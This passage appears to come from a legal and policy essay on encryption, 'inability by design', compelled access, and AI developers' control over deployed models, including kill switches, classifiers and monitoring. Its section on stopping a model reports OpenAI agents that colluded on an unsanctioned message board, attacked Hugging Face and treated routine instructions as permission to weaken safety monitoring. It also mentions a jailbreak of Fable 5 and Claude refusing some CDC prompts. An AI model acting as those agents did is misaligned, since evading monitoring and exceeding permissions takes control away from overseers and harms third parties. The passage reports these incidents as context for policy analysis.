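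Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. After a closed hearing in March 2025, the tribunal refused, and in April it published the parties' names and the general subject. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim.

### American pressure and a narrower notice

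Apple also had help from its home government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. President Trump said the demand was like something you hear about in China. In July 2025 an unnamed British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

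In September the Home Office issued a second notice, which the Financial Times reported was limited to British users. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", which both sides agreed to. It did not rule on whether the first notice had been lawful.

American pressure seems to have protected people outside Britain, but it did nothing for people inside. The Financial Times' sources said that Washington had stopped pressing for the order's withdrawal. It is also unclear who counts as British. Privacy International asks in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* whether the term means residents, citizens or anyone within the country's borders. The answer would determine whether the notice covers an American student in London or a British engineer in California.

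Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature. That is plausible for the second notice, at least for people who never turned the feature on, but it doesn't fit a worldwide notice, because Apple kept offering the feature everywhere outside the UK.

### The tribunal's ruling of November 2026

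Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Before the hearing, two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President, the Attorney General and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) ruled on whether the government could still refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The judges inferred that officials had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. They concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, and that confirming it would not harm national security. They agreed that publishing all the material would cause such harm, and postponed deciding which details to release.

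The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. If the second notice dates from September 2025, it will lapse in September 2027 unless the minister renews or extends it, so a ruling could come shortly before the government has to justify the notice again.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, describes two of Apple's five arguments that the tribunal can hear entirely in public. Apple argues that the power does not cover interception outside Britain, and that the government cannot use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The second argument matters most for inability by design. If Apple wins on it, a company could probably keep offering encryption to which it has no key. If Apple loses, the government could require the company to fix its lack of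 a key.

A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. The spokesperson added that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, post or car, and that elected governments should make decisions about public safety. The claim about maintaining access is partly true, because Apple could read most iCloud backups before it introduced the feature, and investigators would still need a warrant each time. But for an account that uses the feature, Apple would have to get back keys it has deleted and then guard them against everyone else who wanted them.

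### Rules in other countries

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closest to the British law. It lets the Attorney-General order a company to build a new capability if the communications minister approves. The order does not need a judge's approval, but the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired senior judge.

Unlike the British Act, the Australian one forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. It also rules out building a new means of decryption. But the definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Two GCHQ officials once suggested adding a silent police participant to one suspect's chats, and an order to do this would test the definition. The government could call the change selective, while the company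 could repeat the objection that the code would be on everybody's phone. The company seems to have the better argument, since the Act also bars steps likely to put other people's information at risk, but courts had not tested the definition by 2025.

The main US wiretap law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap. Regulators extended it to broadband and some internet calling in 2005. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so in effect Congress allowed carriers to design systems they cannot decrypt. The law also exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots and cloud storage. Compulsory access also carries a security risk. In 2024, US officials found that Chinese hackers had broken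 into several American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to identify the "first originator" of a message, rather than hand over its contents, when a court or the government orders it in a serious case. The government was responding to rumours spread on WhatsApp that had led to mob killings. But WhatsApp can't know in advance which message an investigator will ask about, so it would have to keep a traceable record of every message. It could store a hash of each message with the sender's name, without storing the text, and anyone who had the text could then look up who sent it first. Changing one letter would produce a new hash and a new "originator", so a careful author would be harder to identify than a careless forwarder.

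| Place | What the state can require, or proposes to | Protection for encryption | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Keep or build the ability to help with warrants | The demand must be practicable and proportionate | In force, with Apple's challenge due for hearing in 2027 |
| Australia | Build a new capability | No systemic weakness or new means of decryption | In force since 2018 |
| United States | Make phone and broadband networks tappable | No duty to decrypt without the key | In force since 1994 |
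| India | Identify a message's first sender | No duty to reveal the message itself | Rule made in 2021, WhatsApp's challenge undecided in 2025 |
| Canada | Build and maintain capabilities for access | No systemic vulnerability | Bill C-2, introduced in June 2025 |
| Switzerland | Identify users, keep more data, remove the provider's own encryption | Excludes end-to-end encryption between users | Draft ordinance, open for consultation in early 2025 |
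| European Union | Scan messages for child abuse material | In 2025 member states dropped compulsory scanning from their position | Proposed in 2022, still under negotiation at the end of 2025 |

The Indian case and the Canadian, Swiss and EU proposals were unsettled at the end of 2025, so a company should check their current status before relying on any of them.

### What companies give up when they leave

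Market exit means withdrawing a product or feature from a country rather than obeying its order. Apple did this in a limited way in Britain, where it withdrew one optional setting but kept selling phones and storage.

Apple's withdrawal of the setting harmed its British customers most. Apple keeps the keys to data that the setting would have protected, so anyone who steals those keys can read it. Other governments also benefit, because an American court can order Apple to hand over the same data. The withdrawal affects people abroad too, because Apple may be able to read their messages in a British friend's backup.

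The withdrawal did benefit customers by giving them a sign of the notice. Apple could not legally tell them about it, but it could tell them that the feature was gone, and they could work out why. A company that quietly altered its software to comply would have given them no such sign.

A company can also take the more drastic step of leaving a market completely. In 2023 Signal threatened to leave Britain over a bill that could have required it to scan encrypted messages, and WhatsApp said it would accept being blocked rather than weaken its encryption. That September a minister told Parliament that the regulator would require scanning only when it was technically feasible. The companies' threats may have helped bring about that statement, but so may warnings from security researchers. Both companies stayed in Britain, but the power to require scanning remained in the law, so the government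 could try again.

In 2022, India ordered VPN companies, whose services hide a user's internet address, to record customers' names and addresses and keep them for five years. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their Indian servers, so officials could no longer inspect or seize them. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses through machines in Singapore and Britain, so its customers lost little. But this works only while the government lets its citizens connect to the foreign servers, which it could block.

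### When a threat to leave is credible

A threat is most believable when obeying would cost the company more than leaving. Let s be the share of its customers who live in the country, and q the fraction of its other customers who would abandon a weakened product. Leaving loses s, and complying loses q(1 − s), so leaving is cheaper when

q > s / (1 − s).

WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said in 2023 that 98% of its users lived outside Britain. Leaving Britain would lose WhatsApp fewer users than complying if compliance drove away just over 2% of its users elsewhere. India had roughly 400 million of WhatsApp's two billion or more users, or about 20%, so the threshold there would be about 25%. WhatsApp's lawyer told a Delhi court in April 2024 that the service would leave if it had to break encryption, but the higher threshold made that threat harder to believe than the British one.

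The formula treats all customers as equally valuable and ignores fines, which would make leaving more attractive. It also assumes that the company can only weaken the product everywhere or nowhere. Apple could switch off a feature in one country, so it never had to choose between weakening its product everywhere and leaving that market. Signal is a non-profit with no advertising income to lose and a reputation that depends almost entirely on its encryption, so its threats to leave are easier to believe than those of a company with shareholders.

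What the government would lose also matters. Millions of voters would notice if WhatsApp disappeared, whereas few had ever turned on Advanced Data Protection. A government that mainly wants to reduce the use of strong encryption may even welcome a small service leaving. The people who relied on it, such as journalists' sources or victims of domestic abuse, might then move to an app that protects them less.

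British law may also delay a company's exit from the market. The code lists closing a service among the changes that a company may have to report in advance. During a review, the freeze on changes that reduce a company's ability to help could arguably cover closing the service. Apple's withdrawal of the feature did not raise that problem, because it increased what Apple could hand over.

### Leaving home

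Withdrawing from a foreign market can put a company largely beyond that country's reach if it has no staff, property or customers left there. But if a company withdraws from its home market, the courts there still have power over the company, its directors and its bank accounts, and through them over whatever it controls abroad.

In 2025 Proton responded to the Swiss proposal by announcing that it would move most of its servers out of Switzerland, starting with those for its chatbot, Lumo, and invest in Germany and Norway. This makes the servers harder for Swiss police to seize. But the move was only partial because Proton remained a Swiss company, so a Swiss authority could still order it to use whatever access it had to them. Germany is not clearly safe from access orders either, as Tutanota's case shows.

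To escape its home government's reach, a company has to move its headquarters, its decision-makers and everyone able to change the software. A small messaging service might manage this. A leading American AI developer would also have to find enough chips and electricity abroad, persuade its researchers to emigrate and transfer its model weights out of the country. The US government could forbid that transfer overnight, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

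## Whether courts accept inability as an answer

A developer that stays in its home country may have to tell a judge that it cannot comply. An American judge can consider that answer when deciding whether to order the developer to help, and again when deciding whether to punish it for not helping.

### The test for compelled help

In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court decided how far the All Writs Act, the law prosecutors used against Apple, reaches third parties. FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The telephone company refused to lease them the lines they needed to install the recorders unnoticed.

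The Court upheld the order against the company by five votes to four. It looked at three things:

1. **Closeness to the crime.** The gamblers were using the company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
2. **Burden.** The company regularly used such recorders itself to check bills and detect fraud. The order required little effort, and the government would pay for it.
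3. **Necessity.** The agents had searched the neighbourhood for another place to attach a recorder and found none.

The Court added that judges may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties. The telephone company had a weak argument that the order was burdensome because it already owned and used the equipment.

In the Brooklyn iPhone case, Judge Orenstein found for Apple on all three points. Apple had sold the phone but had no part in Feng's drug dealing. Bypassing locks was not part of Apple's ordinary business, whereas the telephone company recorded dialled numbers in the ordinary course of its business. The government had also made conflicting statements about whether it could open such phones without Apple.

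Orenstein's main reason was that Congress had considered making companies like Apple help and had not done so. For example, it had exempted "information services" from the 1994 wiretap law. The government argued that the All Writs Act exists to fill the gap left by Congress's silence.

The ruling supports inability by design less than it may seem, because the judge decided whether Apple could refuse help that it was at least partly able to give. Prosecutors dropped their appeal in April 2016 after someone gave them the passcode, so no higher court reviewed the decision. In California, Judge Pym had ordered Apple to help with the San Bernardino phone under the same act.

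### A car that could serve as a microphone

In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the FBI's use of a car-assistance system to eavesdrop. Drivers could press a button to reach an operator, and the car called for help automatically if an airbag opened. The system also had a mode for recovering stolen cars that let the company open a line and hear people talking inside. The FBI obtained orders requiring the company to open that line for its agents.

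This case fell under the wiretap law rather than the All Writs Act. The wiretap law requires companies to help "with a minimum of interference" with their service. The car could handle only one call at a time, so while the agents listened, a driver who pressed the emergency button could not reach an operator. Two of the three judges held that "a minimum of interference" rules out disabling the service completely. The dissenting judge thought the law required only that interference be kept as low as the wiretap allowed.

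The company won because of an engineering limit that it had probably not chosen for this purpose. If it had improved the product by adding a second line for emergency calls, the FBI could have listened without disabling anything, and the company's legal argument would have been weaker.

### How design changes the burden

In the San Bernardino case, Apple estimated that writing the FBI's software would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. The government replied that the burden was small for such a large company and resulted from Apple's own decision to build phones that police could not search. The second point has some merit, since a company should not be able to make every order unreasonable by making its product hard to search. But under *New York Telephone*, courts weigh the burden an order would place on a company, and the decision does not require anyone to build products that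 are easy to search.

The last column is a prediction because courts have settled very little about police requests to AI developers for a named user's future prompts, and the wiretap law might apply instead.

| How the service works | What the help would involve | How a court might see the burden |
|---|---|---|
| It stores every chat | Running a search | Light, as for the telephone company |
| It stores nothing but can turn on logging for one account | Changing a setting | Light |
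| Its protected servers run only publicly logged software | Writing and publishing software that searches everybody's prompts | Heavy, with much of the harm falling on other users |
| Users run the model on their own machines | Nothing, unless the developer also supplies updates | Impossible, or heavy if it means altering an update |

### Contempt and the duty to prove inability

If a company does not obey an order, the government can ask the judge to hold it in civil contempt, which usually means fines or jail until it complies. These penalties cannot make someone do what they are unable to do, so inability is normally a defence. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Rylander* (1983), but held that the person claiming inability must produce evidence of it. That person also cannot use the contempt hearing to reargue whether the judge should have issued the order.

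In 2013, a court ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of a Texas encrypted email service called Lavabit, to hand over the private keys that protected customers' connections. He supplied them on paper in print too small to use. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day for contempt, and two days later Levison handed over usable keys and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, largely because Levison had not properly raised his legal objections at the start. A company that cannot comply should therefore explain why, in technical detail, before the judge issues the order.

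### The trust in the Cook Islands

Courts are less sympathetic when people have made themselves unable to comply. Denyse and Michael Anderson, defendants in *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), had sold fraudulent investments in products advertised on late-night television, promising a 50% return within 90 days. Investors lost at least $13 million. The Andersons kept their share in a Cook Islands trust that they managed with a local company.

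The trust's terms removed the Andersons as managers during an "event of duress", which included a court order. When an American judge ordered the couple to bring the money home, they faxed the instruction to the local company. The company declared an event of duress, removed them and refused to return the money. The judge jailed the Andersons for contempt.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding because it did not believe the defendants were unable to comply. They were also the trust's "protectors", which gave them the power to decide whether an event of duress had occurred. The court expressly left open whether a genuine inability to comply would have excused them if they had created it themselves.

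In 2002, another appeals court held that inability is no defence for a person who is responsible for it. The case concerned Stephan Lawrence, a trader who had put his money in a trust in Mauritius about two months before losing a $20.4 million arbitration. He spent more than six years in jail.

### Does the same reasoning apply to a divided key?

A developer that divides a key among outside holders but can still get the shares back would be in much the same position as the Andersons. A term requiring the holders to stop cooperating whenever a court becomes involved would be just as risky, because it works like the duress clause. Some customers set their external key managers to refuse any request labelled as a legal demand, which is similar but easier to defend because the key belongs to the customer and the order is addressed to the provider.

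Dividing the key early does not guarantee that a court will accept inability as an answer. The Andersons set up their trust in 1995, about two years before they joined the fraudulent business, and still went to jail. The control they had kept over the trust counted against them.

The analogy is weaker for a developer that divides its key as a general protection against theft and keeps no way to recover it. The Andersons hid money that a court wanted to preserve for their victims, whereas a developer ordinarily has no duty to keep a working key unless a law or court order already requires it. A developer that destroys a key because it expects an investigation could be prosecuted under a federal law against destroying evidence, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

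A judge could still order the developer to sincerely ask the key holders for help. If they refused and the developer could not overrule them, the developer would have a good defence against contempt. However, no appeals court seems to have ruled on such a case, and a judge who followed the Lawrence decision might reject the defence. The developer should have a dated record of its security reasons for the arrangement, which should work the same way whether or not an order has arrived.

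### Phantom Secure

Designing a system so that its provider cannot comply can also become evidence of a crime. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold modified BlackBerry phones with the camera, microphone and ordinary internet access removed. The phones sent encrypted messages through servers in countries such as Panama, and the company could erase a phone remotely.

Vincent Ramos, the chief executive of the encrypted-phone company Phantom Secure, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2018 to a racketeering conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Ramos had told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that the company had made its phones for drug trafficking. The company also erased phones after police seized them.

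Many legal products, including the iPhone, offer encryption and remote erasure, so the difference lay in what Ramos knew and intended. Knowing that some customers are criminals is usually not enough for liability, at least in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by offering the Islamic State the same service they offered everyone else. A developer that sells strong security to the general public is in a similar position, but an internal message promising a known fraudster that police will find nothing would weaken its defense.

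### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on a blockchain and execute automatically. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. North Korean hackers later used the service to launder stolen money, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022.

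In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use its power over foreign property to sanction the unchangeable contracts. The judges reasoned that nobody could own the contracts because nobody could control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that he could not stop criminals from using the Tornado Cash smart contracts. The judges answered that he and his colleagues had chosen to build them that way and could have included a means of preventing abuse. Pertsev appealed.

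In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. Prosecutors stressed that the developers still ran the website most customers used and could have changed it. Storm was still contesting the verdict at the end of 2025.

The American sanctions case supports the view that inability limits what a state can do to the code, but it does not protect the people who wrote the code. The Dutch judgment is the most worrying of the three for an AI developer, because it treats the lack of a control as a choice the designer may be held responsible for. However, it concerned a service that handled a great deal of stolen money, and it does not make every unchangeable program unlawful.

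### Anthropic's lack of access after delivery

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon feared that the company had too much control over Claude. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The usual complaint is that a developer has too little control, as when prosecutors wanted Apple to have more control over its phones.

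The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before use.

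Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. Because Anthropic could not interfere, it also could not check whether its customer was keeping the agreement.

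These findings rest on evidence that Anthropic supplied and the government did not rebut, so they carry less weight than an independent inspection would. But the government, which had strong reason to contest them, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly change the model's behaviour before delivery. Judge Rita Lin used this argument against the government. She reasoned that if the danger lay in how Anthropic trained the model, signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the punishment. This supported her August finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the statute before her, which covers an "adversary"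 who may sabotage or "subvert" a system.

### Control through training

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and cases under that law go to the D.C. Circuit. A week after Lin's ruling, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

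The 2018 law has a broader definition. As quoted by the D.C. Circuit, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On that reading, a company can be a risk without having a bad motive, so the restrictions Anthropic openly trains into Claude could count against the company.

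Anthropic told the judges that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". As with any software update, a customer can keep an old model that the developer can no longer change, but to get a better one it has to accept whatever the developer trained into it.

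The concern is technically sound, since testing can miss a restriction that appears only in rare situations. It applies to any developer that trains its own models, not just Anthropic. In the California case, the evidence that such restrictions had caused harm was weak. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

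Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential military technology reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders have good reason to want to know in advance what a system will refuse to do, but the government could meet that need by choosing another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

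### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only subversive acts that involve deception. She objected, in a passage quoted by CCIA, that under the majority's reading any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department dislikes would certainly be a risk. She also warned, according to Bot Mutiny, that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

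On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that the department skipped the advance notice Congress required.

| | Control before delivery | Control after delivery |
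|---|---|---|
| California ruling | The possibility of secret changes in training did not justify the designation | Anthropic undisputedly had none, which undermined the Pentagon's original case |
| D.C. Circuit majority | Training restrictions into each new version can make a company a risk, whatever its motive | Having no kill switch is not enough, because the customer will need new versions |
| Dissent | Openly declared restrictions are not "manipulation" | Honest enforcement of a contract is not "manipulation" either |
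| Rehearing petition | A designation should require evidence of hostility or bad motive | The same |

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes. Together they suggest that giving up access to a delivered model can protect a developer against some accusations, but not against complaints about how it trained the model. The contract could list every known restriction, and the developer could give the customer more time for testing. Disclosure would help under Henderson's reading, but probably not under the majority's, which depends on the company's conduct, whether or not the company discloses it.

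The case was still pending in November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a narrower set of threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

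## Abilities a developer may need to keep

A developer is not always safer with fewer abilities. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic could shape its models, while a Dutch court blamed Alexey Pertsev for building a service that nobody could control. A developer may also need some abilities to stop its own systems from doing harm.

### Reading conversations

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that checking each conversation separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Some cases involve stolen customer logins, which are hard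 to spot without watching for unusual behaviour.

A developer that discards each request after checking it cannot combine weak evidence from several requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker's requests are twice as likely as anyone else's to look slightly suspicious. One suspicious request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's to about 1 in 50,000, which is too low to act on. Twenty in a row double the odds 20 times, to about ten to one that the account is an attacker's. The real gain would be smaller because real requests are not independent.

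Anyone with a court order can obtain the same 30 days of logs. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that OpenAI thought it could safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

### Changing a deployed model

After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

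A developer can repair some faults without changing the weights, and could lock the weights while keeping the ability to change the classifier. But the developer could also be ordered to use the classifier, for example to block a political topic or copy one customer's prompts. A developer that has published its weights can't repair either the weights or the classifier on other people's machines.

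### Stopping a model

A control for stopping AI agents is of little use if the agents can alter it. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that an OpenAI system had gone rogue during testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In October, ABC News reported two further cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

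OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. The system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and output also stops if the system fails. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

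Most of the delay is the time people take to decide. If 1,200 agents each produced 100 tokens a second, they would write about 4 million tokens in 35 seconds and 216 million in half an hour. Control Room covers research systems, so its speed doesn't show how fast OpenAI could stop a public product.

After the June export-control order, Anthropic had to stop a model for everyone because it could not tell which users were American. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order's practical effect "a global kill switch". Checking every user's passport would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it would also have created a record of each user's nationality that the government could demand in a later order.

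### Showing a model to an evaluator

Without outside testing, governments and customers have to take a developer's word for what its model can do. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites a test of Anthropic's Mythos by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes people 20 hours. Testing can also help a developer. Anthropic says that in the June dispute, government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

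Evaluators also learn things that a developer may want to keep from a government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies in the federal testing programme may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. Collecting these details in federal systems would also create a target for hackers.

### Duties that assume these abilities

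Several laws and proposals depend on a developer being able to notice incidents, show its model to officials or switch it off.

| Rule | What it asks of a developer | Ability it relies on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Noticing incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report them within 72 hours | Noticing incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
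| EU AI Act | Give the European Commission access to a general-purpose model, and restrict or withdraw it if required | Showing, changing and stopping | In force, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Offer the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to other partners | Showing | In force, but voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the means to shut a model down, and use it when ordered | Stopping | Bill |

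CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has also passed a law requiring annual outside audits of security safeguards. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that sees less of its users' activity will have less to report and may learn of a disaster from the news.

The European Commission can request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can do so when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the Act covers.

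The American order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which models it covers. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ball and Frazier had argued in May that the president probably lacked the power to require such testing. They read the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power as a way to study industrial supply, and thought that using it to review models would stretch it.

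It is hard to judge how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House added another executive order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation. Companies know that the government shut off two of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the June order, so they may hesitate to decline an invitation.

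The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that killed ten people. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, 80 times the daily fine the government first sought from Yahoo in 2008.

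### The case for lawful access

In April 2015 someone shot and killed Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her front door in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Her family told investigators that she kept a diary on her iPhone. The phone ran iOS 8, Apple could not open it, and the murder was still unsolved a year later. The usual privacy objection hardly applies, because the phone belonged to the victim and her family wanted the police to read it.

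Supporters of lawful access argue that a judge should weigh privacy against the needs of a murder investigation, as judges do for a warrant to search a bedroom or a safe. They add that voters never chose phone makers to make that decision.

The argument for keeping some access is stronger for chatbots than for messaging apps in one respect. Police can often get a readable copy of a message from its recipient, but a conversation with a chatbot has no other human participant. If the server keeps nothing and the user deletes the history, there may be no record of a conversation in which someone planned a poisoning.

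### Replies to it

One reply is that police access weakens security for everyone. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that such access makes systems more complicated and creates valuable targets for attackers. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

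A later government may also use the access differently. The US Census Bureau had promised people confidentiality, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The next year the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Data that an AI developer never collected would be safe from such a change.

Police have sometimes overstated the problem, and they also have other sources of evidence. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted. The Washington Post put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000. French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and the operation had led to 6,558 arrests by June 2023, according to Europol. However, hacking on that scale takes rare skills and exposes many people's messages at once, and a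 local detective with one locked phone cannot do it.

These replies are persuasive against forcing every company to build a means of access. They are much weaker against a warrant for something a company already stores, because handing over one suspect's file creates no new weakness in the product. A legislature can answer the complaint about unelected companies by openly banning such designs or permitting them, as the 1994 US wiretap law does. None of this helps the Mills family, and anyone defending inability by design has to accept that it will leave some crimes unsolved.

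### Automated checks that nobody reads

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to detect misuse without letting Anthropic's staff read conversations. Customers can store their logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of misuse, such as weapons development or stolen logins, and send any warnings to the customer's reviewers. Anthropic planned to introduce the safeguards gradually from autumn 2026.

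OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations. The system sends OpenAI what Axios describes as a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI requires customers to provide storage they control, and reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

Sending warnings to the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, but badly when the customer is the one misusing the model.

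A government could widen either system by ordering the developer to change what the automated check looks for. Suppose the program may send the developer only one of eight codes per account each day. That is 3 bits of information, or 90 bits a month, while a 1,000-token conversation takes up about 32,000 bits. A month of codes could not carry the conversation, but a single bit could reveal whether a user had mentioned a particular protest.

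Outsiders therefore need to know which program is running, even if the size of the signal is limited. A developer could run the check on a server that its operators cannot access and record every version of the program in a public log. In its announcement, Anthropic promises customers control over storage and keys but does not mention attestation of the program that reads the logs.

### A control that can only stop

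A developer could also build a stop control with no other powers:

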